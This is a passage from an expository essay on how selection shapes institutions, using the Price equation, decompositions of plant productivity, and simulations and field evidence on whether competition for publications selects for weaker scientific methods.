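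A covariance can be written as a slope times a variance, Cov(w, z) = β Var(z). Zhong and colleagues used this to fit a straight line across 23 points in time, taking the slope as the strength of selection and the intercept as the effect of everything else. Administrative rules had a positive slope (0.117) and a negative intercept, meaning that servers with a larger proportion of these rules tended to gain members, while other forces reduced the rules' use. Information rules also had a positive slope (0.147) but no clear opposing effect. For communication and economic rules, neither the slope nor the intercept differed significantly from zero.

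So selection and within-unit change can have opposite effects on the same institution, as in the example of the three labs. But the estimates are less secure than the equation, which holds exactly in any one month, because the fitted line assumes that selection was equally strong throughout the two years. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a second analysis that let conditions alternate between two states. It suggested that information rules would spread fastest if they made up about 70% of the mix, because other rules sustain a server during periods when information rules are less useful. Removing the roughly 70,000 servers that died within a month must also have hidden some of the harshest selection.

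Zhong and colleagues call everything outside the covariance "stochastic", but it includes deliberate choices by administrators and probably some of what Zhong and colleagues regard as selection. They argue that the rules of successful servers spread partly because other servers copy them. But w counts only players, so when an existing server copies a successful one, this counts as a change within the copying server.

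They also did not measure a target. Membership determines which rules spread, but as they point out, how widely a rule spreads does not show whether players enjoy the server more. Testing for a Goodhart effect would require a second Price equation with players' satisfaction as the trait.

### Productivity in growing, new and closing plants

Economists arrived at nearly the same formula when they asked why an industry becomes more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used census data on US manufacturing plants. If plant productivity is p, the industry average is P, a plant's share of the industry is s and a prime marks the later date, the change in the average is

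ΔP = Σ sΔp + Σ (p − P)Δs + Σ ΔsΔp + Σ s′(p′ − P) − Σ s(p − P)

The first three sums cover plants that existed at both dates, the fourth covers new plants and the last covers plants that closed. Productivity here means output relative to labour, capital and materials combined, and it rose by about 10% in the average industry between 1977 and 1987. The table shows how Foster and colleagues divided this growth using the formula above and a variant that uses shares and productivity averaged across the two dates.

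| Source of growth | Formula above | Variant with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Within: plants improved, at their old shares | 48% | 65% |
| Between: plants that began above average gained share | −8% | 10% |
| Cross: plants that improved also gained share | 34% | (divided between the two rows above) |
| Net entry: new plants replaced closed ones | 26% | 25% |

About a quarter of the growth came from the replacement of old plants by new ones under either method. Selection among the plants that survived is harder to pin down, because the answer depends on the cross term. Holm shows that this is essentially the only difference from the Price equation, which counts the cross term as within-unit change. Frank also discusses another version,

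Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz)

which counts it as selection. (Here z′ is the successors' trait value.) In the US data, selection among surviving plants contributed −8% of growth on the first reading and +26% on the second.

For the three labs, the cross term is −0.005. Price's version gives 0.025 for selection and −0.0083 for within-lab change, the version with z′ gives 0.020 and −0.0033, and the variant with averages gives 0.0225 and −0.0058. All three add up to the same total. Okasha prefers the version with z′ because it keeps success out of the within-unit term. Its covariance also expresses his condition, mentioned earlier, that the labs with the most students must have the quickest students. Frank sees a use for both this version and Price's. If a lab is in such disarray that it leaves no successors, what its students would have learned affects E(Δz) but not the future of the field.

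The cross term also depends on the choice of weights. For output per hour, it was +37% when Foster and colleagues weighted plants by output and −14% when they weighted them by hours worked. Measurement error could explain part of this difference. If a plant overstates its hours, it looks larger and less productive than it is, which creates a false negative relationship between size and productivity. But some of the negative relationship was real. Steel mills shrank drastically in the early 1980s, and the shrinking plants became much more productive.

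A plant that closes needs no new term in the Price equation, because it is simply a unit with w = 0. Newcomers do, because they have no predecessor from which they could differ. If newcomers make up a fraction p of the later population and their average trait value is z*, Frank's simplified version of an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith gives

Δz̄ = (1 − p)[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] + p(z* − z̄)

If a tenth of the later field were outside labs with a false-positive rate of 0.03, the average in the three-lab example would rise to 0.123 instead of 0.133. The measured contribution of newcomers depends on what they are compared with. The formulas above compare them with the old average, and *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* argues that the usual methods give biased measures of both entry and exit.

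The productivity studies also have a proxy problem. Researchers rarely know what each plant charges, so they usually measure output by its sales value, which makes a plant with high prices look more productive than it is. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) therefore ask, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, whether markets select for productivity or for profitability. The same accounting works for people, as in Edward Lazear's study of pay at the windscreen company Safelite. Frank has also extended the Price equation to learning algorithms.

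### Limits

The equation holds for any two populations once we link the members of the later one to those of the earlier one, so it can't explain anything by itself. As *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) points out, it requires no causal assumptions and gives neither of its terms a mechanism. A positive covariance between sloppy methods and success may mean that the methods bring success, or that labs in fashionable areas tend to be both sloppy and well funded. We need an experiment or a causal model to tell which.

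Some critics consider the equation empty. Frank quotes a group led by Matthijs van Veelen, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology but defends it as a notation that makes hidden relationships easier to see. His defense seems right for the study of Goodhart effects. The equation can't show that selection caused a decline, but it specifies what one would have to measure and rules out any account in which the parts don't add up to the total.

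The Price equation also covers only one step. This year's covariance doesn't determine next year's, because the population will have changed. Forecasting requires a model of how success depends on the trait and how successors inherit it. Loose analogies to the equation are another danger. Pillai and Gouhier (2018), in *On the use and abuse of Price equation concepts in ecology*, argue that ecologists spent more than a decade using a supposed measure of selection that looked like Price's formula but measured nothing real.

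In culture, it is often unclear who succeeded whom. Borgstede notes that two people can influence each other, which makes each both the cultural parent and the offspring of the other. Suppose the three labs all keep their size, but the careful one adopts the quick one's methods, so its false-positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and the field's average rises by 0.05. If each lab counts as its own successor, the whole rise is within-unit change. If the unit is the method, the quick method now has two successors and the careful one has none, so the whole rise is selection. Both analyses are correct. Borgstede's version of the equation lets a lab descend partly from itself and partly from others, but he concedes that the amount of influence is often hard to measure.

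The length of the time step can change the result just as much. Suppose two labs of equal size each have a false-positive rate of 0.10. In the first year, one lab's rate rises to 0.14. In the second year, that lab grows to three-quarters of the field. The average rate goes from 0.10 to 0.12 and then to 0.13. With yearly steps, 0.02 of the increase is within-unit change and 0.01 is selection. With a single two-year step, all 0.03 is within-unit change, because both labs started with the same rate.

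Holm found a similar pattern in the Danish data. Productivity grew by 16.8% between 2000 and 2008. When he compared only the first and last years, selection among firms within industries contributed 4.76 percentage points and learning within firms contributed 4.88. When he added up eight yearly steps, selection contributed 17.19 points and learning −3.67. A researcher could therefore accurately report from the same data either that learning contributed about as much as selection or that its contribution was negative.

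Holm also warns against judging the strength of selection by how closely a trait correlates with success. Between 2007 and 2010, the correlation between a firm's initial productivity and its later growth was only 0.03, yet selection accounted for 83% of the rise in productivity. Because the covariance is a slope times a variance, selection can shift the average a lot even when the slope is small, if firms differ enough in productivity. The same would be true of labs, so selection could make a field less reliable even if sloppy methods poorly predict which labs will thrive.

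## Simulations of science in which honest labs evolve worse methods

The Price equation alone cannot track a field over many generations, so Smaldino and McElreath gave their simulation explicit rules for how labs succeed and pass on their methods. None of its 100 labs ever changes its own methods. They built the simulation partly to explain why psychologists and other scientists kept running underpowered studies despite decades of warnings.

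### The rules

Each lab has a power W, the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. It also has an effort e, between 1 and 100, which stands for all the care it takes to avoid false positives. Labs start with W = 0.8 and e = 75. In each time step, a lab begins a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

so careful labs complete fewer studies. One hypothesis in ten is true. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, and a false one gives a positive result with probability

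α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

The second formula expresses a trade-off between power and false positives. A lab that declares every hypothesis true detects every real effect, but it also gets a positive result for every false hypothesis (W = 1 gives α = 1). Only effort lets a lab combine high power with few false positives. In the basic version, labs publish all their positive results and no negative ones.

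After each step, the program draws ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most credit founds a new lab. In the basic version, credit is the number of papers published. The new lab inherits its parent's effort, but one time in a hundred it changes by a random amount, typically about one point. These mutations raise effort as often as they lower it, and existing labs never change their effort, so a large and lasting fall in average effort has to come from the covariance term of the Price equation.

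### What a lab gains by taking less care

The formulas give the following figures for a lab with a power of 0.8.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies per step | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false | True findings per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.078 | 36% | 0.050 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 82% | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 88% | 0.080 |

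Out of 1,000 studies at effort 75, 80 detect a real effect and 45 are false positives, so 36% of the positive results are wrong. At effort 1, 80 studies still detect a real effect, but 600 are false positives. A careless lab at effort 1 publishes almost nine times as many papers, mainly because each of its studies is 5.4 times as likely to produce a publishable result. It also runs 1.6 times as many studies.

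The careless lab also makes more true discoveries than the careful one, because it tests more hypotheses and the model assumes that carelessness doesn't reduce its statistical power. But readers can trust a smaller share of its papers. Someone who cared only about the number of true findings, and could pick them out without effort, would prefer the careless lab.

### The runs

Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of their simulation 50 times for a million steps. When they held effort at 75 and let power evolve, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so labs found support for every hypothesis they tested. Smaldino and McElreath consider this case unrealistic because institutions can check at least some aspects of power. When they held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort collapsed, so false positives and false discoveries rose.

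*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) reproduced the decline and plotted individual runs. The false-positive rate typically rose slowly for a long time and then jumped to its maximum of 0.67. Only 0.2% of runs avoided this within 800,000 steps. The rise speeds up because, under the model's formulas, cutting effort increases a lab's output by more when its effort is already low. Near the start, a lab that lowers its effort from 75 to 74 publishes only 0.6% more, an advantage that luck easily outweighs, while a lab that later goes from 5 to 4 publishes 12% more.

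The collapse takes thousands of small inherited changes and a very long time. One lab dies per step, so a lab lives for about 100 steps, and a million steps is about 10,000 lab lifetimes. Larger or more frequent mutations would speed up the collapse. Nobody knows the right values for real labs, so the simulation provides evidence about the direction of change but almost none about its pace.

### Why replication doesn't stop the decline

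If other labs repeat published studies, they should eventually expose a lab that publishes false positives. Smaldino and McElreath set terms that look very favourable to this remedy. Labs can publish every replication, for half the credit of a new finding. A successful replication earns the original lab a bonus of 0.1, and a failed one costs it 100, as much as it would gain from 100 new papers. Yet even when replications made up 25% or 50% of all studies, effort only fell more slowly and still reached the bottom. (Estimates for psychology put the actual share at about 1%.)

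To find out why, they ran a short version without births or deaths, in which half the labs had an effort of 75 and half an effort of 15. (According to a 2023 correction, the original article and its preprint misprint these values as 0.75 and 0.15.) With enough replication, careful labs earned more credit on average, but a few careless labs were lucky enough not to be exposed, and these had the highest credit of all.

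Suppose that other labs expose 70% of careless labs. The average careless lab then has a payoff far below zero. But if five of the ten labs in a draw are careless, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them escapes exposure. A lab that escapes has about two and a half times as many new findings as a typical careful lab, so it will probably win the draw, and only the winner founds a new lab. The outcome therefore depends on the chance of being caught. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would change little, because a lab that loses a draw leaves no successor, however low its payoff.

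In the main simulation, a paper probably has little chance of being replicated while the lab that wrote it still exists. Replicators choose at random from a literature that grows to a million results, and even if half of all studies are replications, the labs carry out only 3,000 to 5,000 replications in one lab's lifetime. Replication has a much stronger effect in the short version, which starts with fewer than 200 papers. Replication therefore fails in the long runs partly because it comes too late to affect anyone's career. That may be realistic, but it does not show that replication cannot work.

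In another experiment, labs could also inherit and mutate their tendency to replicate, which started at 1% of studies. Smaldino and McElreath reported that it rose slowly to about 8%. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, traced this result to a coding error. Kohrt had rebuilt the simulation from its written description without looking at the original code, and only this result differed. In the original program, every lab used the starting rate instead of its own, so the inherited rates drifted without affecting how often labs replicated. In the corrected version, replications rise to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps and then decline.

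This boom follows from the credit rules. A replication always earns 0.5, four times the average for a new study at effort 75, which earns 0.125 because only one in eight comes out positive. Replicating labs get their credit whatever the result, so effort only slows them down, and it falls. Once effort is below about 3.6, more than half of all new studies come out positive, and new work again earns more than replication. Kohrt and colleagues attribute the initial decline in effort to selection for low-effort replications. The final state is the same as originally reported, as are the results of the runs with fixed replication rates, which the error did not affect.

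### When care also leads to better hypotheses

In this model, a lab draws its hypotheses from a grab bag, and effort does nothing to improve the draw. An earlier mathematical model by the same pair, McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, had already identified the share of true hypotheses as one of the two most important influences on a field's reliability, along with the false-positive rate. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let labs influence that share. A lab that works on theory, or reads widely, can avoid testing ideas that were never likely to be true. The probability that its hypothesis is true becomes

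P(T) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

which rises from b₀ at the lowest effort toward b₁ at very high effort. In their main example b₀ is 0.01 and b₁ is 0.25.

Under these conditions, effort rose and false positives stayed rare, even though labs still competed only on publications and nobody replicated anything. When Stewart and Plotkin instead gave all labs the better hypotheses, 25% of them true, regardless of effort, effort collapsed, so good hypotheses protect a field only if careless labs lose access to them.

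Their equations use a different formula for false positives, with a floor that even the most careful lab cannot get below. Suppose the floor is 4% and labs detect every true effect. A lab with an effort of 1 calls everything true and publishes one paper per step, 99% of them false. At effort 2, its output falls to 0.19 papers per step. Output then rises slightly to a peak of 0.21 near effort 7, where about 15% of papers are false, and declines slowly after that. A lab at the peak that takes a little less care loses more output through bad hypotheses than it gains through speed and false positives. With free hypotheses there is no such peak, and a lab at effort 7 raises its output by about 2% by dropping to 6.

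The system therefore has two stable outcomes. A field that starts with reasonably careful labs can stay careful, while one that starts with very careless labs gets worse. Good science also requires that theory can distinguish strong hypotheses from weak ones, and that careful work can reduce false positives enough.

However, the good outcome is best only among nearby levels of effort. In the example above, a lab that jumped from effort 7 to effort 1 would publish almost five times as much. No lab in the model makes this jump, because effort changes only in small steps and every intermediate position is worse. A real lab might well make it, for instance by adopting a crude method from another field. Stewart and Plotkin acknowledge that careless, attention-grabbing publication is likely to be a stable state in every field. Their result refutes the claim that competition for publications must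 ruin methods, but it doesn't show that careful science beats every alternative.

Replication is more useful in this model than in the original one. It fails without theory, but with theory it can move a field from the bad outcome to the good one and make up for somewhat weaker methods. Replication has to be a fixed policy to work this way. When labs could inherit different replication rates, replication declined, and for some settings a high rate even moved a careful field back toward the bad outcome.

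### Credit, luck and citations

The advantage of lucky labs doesn't depend on false positives. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) used the same scheme of births and deaths to study ambition. Its conservative labs succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Its risky labs succeed much less often but earn more when they do, and their chances of success vary from lab to lab. When a risky success earned ten units, the average risky lab could expect 0.5 units per round, compared with 0.8 for a conservative lab. Yet each type took over the field equally often, because the labs with the most credit were mostly risky. Risky labs did even better when competition was fiercer, with more labs drawn at a time and only the best reproducing.

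The result could reverse depending on what students inherited. With seven units per success, risky labs tended to win if students inherited their supervisor's success rate, but conservative labs tended to win if students got a random one, because the students of a very successful risky lab were then no better than those of other risky labs. So a large reward may fail to spread a practice if the part that earns the reward can't be taught. Low effort spreads so well in Smaldino and McElreath's model partly because anyone can learn it.

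O'Connor's "credit" is meant to include citations, fame and awards, but the labs in her model do not cite one another. *Examining the Role of Incentives in Scholarly Publishing with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bernardi, Medvet and colleagues, 2023) does simulate citations, with 1,000 authors and 60 journals over 20 years. The simulated authors learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, and none of them leaves or trains a successor. All the change therefore happens within individual authors, which makes the model a useful contrast to models of selection.

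It also produced quantity at the expense of quality. When authors were rewarded for the true quality of each accepted paper, they wrote about 57,000 papers, only 3% of them in the top third of the quality scale, because several mediocre papers add up to more than one excellent one. When the reward was the journal's impact factor (roughly, how often its recent papers are cited), they published only about 17,000, and total quality was about a third as high because so much work was never published. Learning and selection can push a field in similar directions, and an observer could not tell from a count of papers which had been at work.

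Smaldino and McElreath expect that rewarding publication in prestigious journals would change their results only somewhat. Such rewards would also select for surprising findings, which are more likely to be false.

Some newer models apply selection to things other than labs. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) models how theories spread. Its simulated scientists run experiments and tend to adopt whichever theories look most successful on the data they have. The model leaves out prestige, so any gap between apparent and real success must come from the learning itself. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) extends Smaldino and McElreath's argument to AI research and adds reviewers who also adapt, whereas journals in the original model never change what they accept. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* generalizes the idea beyond science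 by treating the proxy in any competitive system as the cultural counterpart of biological fitness.

### Reforms tested in simulation

In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) tested several reforms in a simplified version of the model. Labs differ only in their false-positive rate, which starts at 0.05, and careful work no longer takes extra time. Labs must win grants to pay for their studies, and new labs still descend from those that publish the most.

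Giving grants at random worked no better in the long run than giving them to the labs with the most papers. A lottery removes selection for output from funding but does nothing to oppose it in hiring. Giving grants to the labs with the lowest false-positive rates worked well as long as grants were small. With large grants it could fail, because a lab that was lucky early on could run on one grant for a long time and publish as much as possible.

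Publishing negative results helped only when journals treated them almost exactly like positive ones. Suppose journals accept 90% of negative results. A lab with a false-positive rate of 0.05 then publishes about 91 of every 100 studies. A lab whose false hypotheses always test positive publishes nearly all 100, which is enough of an advantage for selection to favor it.

Better peer review made the published literature more reliable, but the labs' methods still got worse. If reviewers stop 90% of false positives, the careful lab publishes about 8 papers per 100 studies and the careless one 17, so careless labs still take over. But the share of the careless lab's papers that are false falls from 92% without review to 53%.

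The most promising reform was a lottery that excluded the worst labs. In many cases, barring labs with false-positive rates of 30% or more cut the share of false discoveries by 60% compared with a pure lottery. Reserving even a fifth of grants for the most rigorous labs also helped. But in both schemes the funder knows each lab's true false-positive rate, so it can select directly on the target. Smaldino and colleagues call this a best case and admit that rigour is notoriously hard to judge. A funder that relied on a visible sign of rigour would be using a new proxy, which could fail in the same way as the old one.

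Barnett and colleagues simulated random audits of labs with at least 50 papers. Auditors close a lab if its false-positive rate is in the worst third. The audited lab, its parent and its offspring then each raise their effort by five points. Auditing 1.35% of all papers prevented the collapse in 71% of runs, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%. Most of the benefit came from labs raising their effort rather than from closures, so in Price equation terms the audits worked mainly through within-lab change. However, Barnett and colleagues assumed this increase in effort, which is large next to a typical mutation of one point, and the simulation does not show whether real labs would react so strongly.

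### Which assumptions matter

O'Connor calls models like hers "how-possibly" explanations, which show that a process could produce an outcome without showing that it did. The term also fits Smaldino and McElreath's model. It shows that methods can deteriorate without cheating or strategy, and the independent versions by Kohrt and by Barnett make it unlikely that a programming error produced the main result.

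Smaldino and McElreath believe that their conclusion holds if either negative results are harder to publish or less effort means more output. The funding model supports this, since methods still deteriorate in it without the second assumption. The rule that only the best of ten labs reproduces also seems unnecessary. When Smaldino and colleagues instead gave every lab a chance to reproduce in proportion to its number of papers, the results were only slightly milder. But Smaldino and McElreath did not test their model systematically across its settings, and Stewart and Plotkin's result shows that one plausible change can reverse the outcome.

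Two other assumptions matter more: students must take on their supervisors' level of care, and careers must depend on the number of papers, with little or no reward for being right. Smaldino and McElreath say that volume is rarely the only thing that counts, and that in some fields the quality of the work and the respect of peers may be enough to offset its influence.

All these models also leave out coauthorship, which lets researchers lengthen their publication lists without taking less care. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) examined more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five broad fields. Recent cohorts appear on more papers than earlier ones, but output per person is flat or falling in every field once credit for each paper is divided among its authors. In the middle of the simulated collapse, each lab's output would be rising several-fold, which is hard to reconcile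 with these findings. They are compatible with very slow selection, or with a collapse that ended before 1996, when the data begin.

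## Field evidence from science: are weaker methods being selected?

Real science will follow the simulations only if labs differ in how careful they are, students adopt the methods of the labs that train them, and less careful labs compete more successfully for jobs, grants and students. Under these conditions, the average study should become less reliable even if no researcher ever changes how they work.

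The usual incentive explanation requires less than this, only that researchers notice what is rewarded and adjust. It predicts that the same people will do weaker work once the rewards change, while the selection account predicts that each person's work will stay much the same while the mix of people changes. Researchers can respond to a new rule within a year or two, but selection is slower because some people have to leave and others' students have to take their places. A change in a field's average is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because it is the sum of both parts of the Price equation.

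### Five decades of low statistical power

Smaldino and McElreath's main field evidence is the statistical power of published studies. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen showed that most psychology studies had very low power and urged his colleagues to do better. Two later reviews gathered 25 surveys of papers from 1960 to 1984 and found no improvement. Smaldino and McElreath added 19 more surveys, bringing the total to 44 and extending the coverage to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect (a difference of 0.2 standard deviations) was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no trend over time, and the year accounted for about 0.1% of the variation.

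Running low-powered studies might give a lab more positive results to publish for the same budget. A study that compares two groups needs about 80 people in each for a power of 0.24, and about 390 in each for a power of 0.80, so a lab can run five small studies or one large one. If the effect is real, the five small studies produce 1.2 positive results on average and the large one produces 0.8. If there is no effect, the usual 5% error rate leads to an average of 0.25 false positives from the small studies and 0.05 from the large one.

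If ignorance were the only problem, fifty years of warnings should have raised statistical power, so something probably worked against them. Selection is a good candidate, because a lab that heeds the warnings publishes less and trains fewer successors. But a flat average shows only that the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation add up to zero. They may cancel out, or both may be zero because everyone keeps using the customary sample size and sample size doesn't affect anyone's career. Average power would also stay flat if researchers deliberately chose small studies to get ahead.

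The simulations also predict that care declines rather than staying level. They fit the surveys only if power was already close to its lowest workable level in 1960, or if reformers raised it about as fast as selection lowered it. The comparison is loose in any case, because "power" in the model covers the whole research process, including flexible analysis, so it can be high even when samples are small.

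Smaldino and McElreath concede that the evidence cannot separate selection from deliberate strategy, and they expect that both occur. They also note that the statistical misunderstandings common among psychologists mostly make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that would hurt a career are much rarer. Selection would produce this pattern by removing the people who make costly mistakes. But people are also slow to question a mistake that suits them, which could produce the same pattern without selection.

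Their evidence on hiring comes from Brischoux and Angelier, who examined the records of evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organization. The average recruit had 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. This suggests fiercer competition, but to measure selection, one would have to compare the people hired with those turned down. If all applicants had twice as many papers as before, the average recruit would too, even if the committee ignored publication counts. Longer author lists could also explain part of the rise, as they do in Leibel's data on early-career researchers. The figures also don't cover how the recruits did their research.

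### Do unreliable papers attract more citations?

Citations are easier to study than careers, and universities use them in promotion decisions. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared 80 papers from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*, all of which three large projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, a gap of about 16 a year. The average paper in those psychology journals received between three and six citations a year.

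Experts who bet on the results before the replications predicted many of the failures, and the papers they expected to fail had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting. The citation gap did not narrow after the failed replications were published, and only 12% of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, did find a penalty in a larger sample of 228 psychology papers. A published failure to replicate was associated with an average fall of 14% in the original paper's citations over 14 years, and the effect grew with time. This penalty is mild compared with the one in the simulations, where a single failed replication cancelled the credit for 100 papers and methods still got worse.

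Most other studies do not find that unreliable papers have more citations in the first place. Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi found no significant difference between psychology papers that replicated and those that did not, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. In systems biology, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found the opposite of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result. Between 2013 and 2020, papers with reproducible models received 3.4 more citations on average, an advantage of about 30%. (Reproducing a model is usually a lower hurdle than repeating an experiment with new subjects.)

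*One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) has the largest data set, with p-values extracted from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Bogdan calls a significant result "fragile" if its p-value is 0.01 or more, since well-powered studies should produce few such results. Recent articles receive 22% more citations when under 10% of their significant results are fragile than when over 60% are.

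The disagreement may be partly because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked only at top journals. If these journals accept papers that are either very interesting or very solid, the two qualities will be negatively related among accepted papers even if they are unrelated among all papers. The articles' age may matter too, since Bogdan notes that the earlier studies overwhelmingly used articles from before 2017. But age can't be the whole explanation. Bogdan adds in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* that articles with stronger results already tended to receive more citations before the crisis.

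The evidence does not support the idea that unreliable work generally earns more citations, and in psychology today, reliable work seems to be cited more. This is a problem for the selection account but does not refute it, because the simulated labs compete on the number of papers they publish, not on citations.

### Productive researchers and prestigious universities

A more direct test is whether the researchers who publish the most also produce the least reliable work. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi trained a machine-learning model on the text of psychology papers that others had tried to replicate. They used it to estimate the chance of replication for more than 14,000 papers published in six leading journals between 2000 and 2019. The University of Notre Dame reports that papers were more likely to replicate if their first author had more career citations. Medical Xpress' *New AI tool identifies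 factors that predict* (2023) adds that the same is true of the number of papers an author has published. If weaker methods were being selected, we would expect the opposite relationship.

*Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) criticizes this method because some of the 388 training studies were duplicates and the model's predictions correlate with features, such as writing style, that do not cause a study to replicate. The model may therefore give higher scores to papers that merely read as if an experienced author wrote them. However, the link with an author's citations also appeared in actual replications, where writing style could not have affected the outcome so directly.

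Career age is probably a bigger problem. Total papers and citations grow over a career, so the result may reflect researchers' experience rather than their productivity. In psychology, the first author is also often a student or postdoc rather than the head of the lab. A fair test of the simulations would compare lab heads over the same number of years.

Evidence from biomedical research in Brazil comes closer to such a comparison and shows the opposite result. When Brazilian labs repeated experiments from the country's own literature, the results held up less well if the original paper's last author, usually the head of the lab, had published more papers over five years. The correlation was −0.31 with one measure of replication and −0.18 with another. Selection for careless methods requires this relationship, but it is modest here and comes from a small number of techniques in one country.

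Selection could also act through universities. Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that a small number of elite universities train most new tenure-track professors. If these universities used weaker methods than others, most new professors would learn the weaker methods.

Two studies found signs that weaker methods are being selected. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* checked claims about the immune system of fruit flies, from articles published between 1959 and 2011, against later research. Other publications had verified 61% of the claims and challenged 6.8%, while 23.8% had no published test. Claims from higher-ranked universities were more likely to be challenged, and this held in nearly all the alternative analyses. Claims in the most prestigious journals also seemed less reliable, but that association was not significant after adjusting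 for university rank and other factors.

Famous universities may attract more scrutiny. The main analysis grouped untested claims with verified ones, so if other researchers rarely test claims from less prestigious universities, those universities look more reliable than they are. A reviewer raised this objection, and the association with university rank weakened when the analysis left out untested claims. The published record may also overstate the field's reliability. When the researchers tested a selection of unexamined claims themselves, only 16% held up, although they had deliberately chosen many that looked suspicious.

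In psychology, Bogdan found that the share of fragile results is about 3.5 percentage points higher at the top-ranked university than at the one ranked 1,000th. About two-thirds of this association disappears when the analysis accounts for the papers' wording, which reflects their topics and methods. Top universities do more research on patients, hormones and the brain, and more experiments that last several days, all of which make large samples expensive. Their weaker results may therefore come mostly from harder questions rather than less care. Students inherit research topics as well as habits, so a field could still drift toward questions that produce weaker results without its methods getting worse.

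Youyou, Yang and Uzzi found no significant link between replication and the prestige of an author's institution. Even if the link the other two studies found is real, it may be too small to have much effect within a few academic generations.

### Do students inherit their advisers' methods?

If researchers don't pass their habits on to the people they train, selection only filters the current researchers, and the winners' habits disappear when they retire. But no study appears to have measured how similar researchers are to their mentors in how carefully they work.

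Students' methods very likely resemble their lab's to some degree, because students learn in the lab how many participants to recruit and when to discard an odd measurement. But they also learn from statistics courses, reviewers and journal rules, which push everyone in a field toward the same habits. The stronger these common influences are, the less labs differ and the less there is for selection to act on. Okasha's condition would also have to hold, meaning that the labs that place the most students are those whose students have the weakest methods.

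One could test this by linking records of advisers and students to a measure such as the share of fragile results. The test would have to compare students of different advisers in the same specialty and years, since people who study similar things will have similar results whoever trained them. It should also use work the students did after they left, because a joint paper directly reflects the adviser's methods. Bogdan has released data that could supply the measure. Bogdan also made a preliminary attempt to study researchers who moved between universities, which might show whether they keep their habits when they move, but did not report the results.

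In the research on fruit flies, *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* recorded whether 146 heads of labs had earlier been the first author of a paper on fly immunity in someone else's lab. After adjusting for other factors, the analysis found that this made no statistically significant difference to how well their claims held up. Even a clear difference would have shown only that training in the field matters, not that students copy a particular adviser.

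### Trends in reliability

Psychology's "replication crisis" began around 2012, with widespread reports that well-known findings did not replicate. The field's results have since become stronger. Bogdan found that the share of significant results that are fragile fell from 32% in 2004–2011 to just over 26% in 2024, and that every subfield improved. The median sample in social psychology was about 80 to 100 people for much of the decade up to 2014 and has since risen to about 250, according to the Association for Psychological Science. In other subfields, samples are 50% to 100% larger than they were a decade ago. The replication scores that Youyou, Yang and Uzzi estimated also rose between 2010 and 2019.

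If every test had a power of 80%, about 26% of significant results would be fragile, almost exactly the current figure. But a mix of strong and weak tests can produce a similar share, so we can't infer the typical study's power from it. If half of a field's significant results came from tests with a power near 100% and half from tests with a power of 50%, only 23% would be fragile, a smaller share than in psychology today. The fragile share is also only a moderate guide to replication. When Bogdan used it to predict the outcomes of 113 replication attempts, the predictions were correct 63.7% of the time.

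The largest recent replication project found less sign of progress. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, and the median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project chose only positive results, which tend to include errors that inflate the effect.

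The replication rate in that project did not change significantly with the year of publication, but 164 papers are too few to detect a moderate trend. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 15 percentage points between the earlier and later halves of the sample. The sample also ends in 2018, only a few years after sample sizes in psychology began to rise quickly. The project therefore gives little support to either a steady decline or a recovery, though it shows that low reliability extends well beyond psychology.

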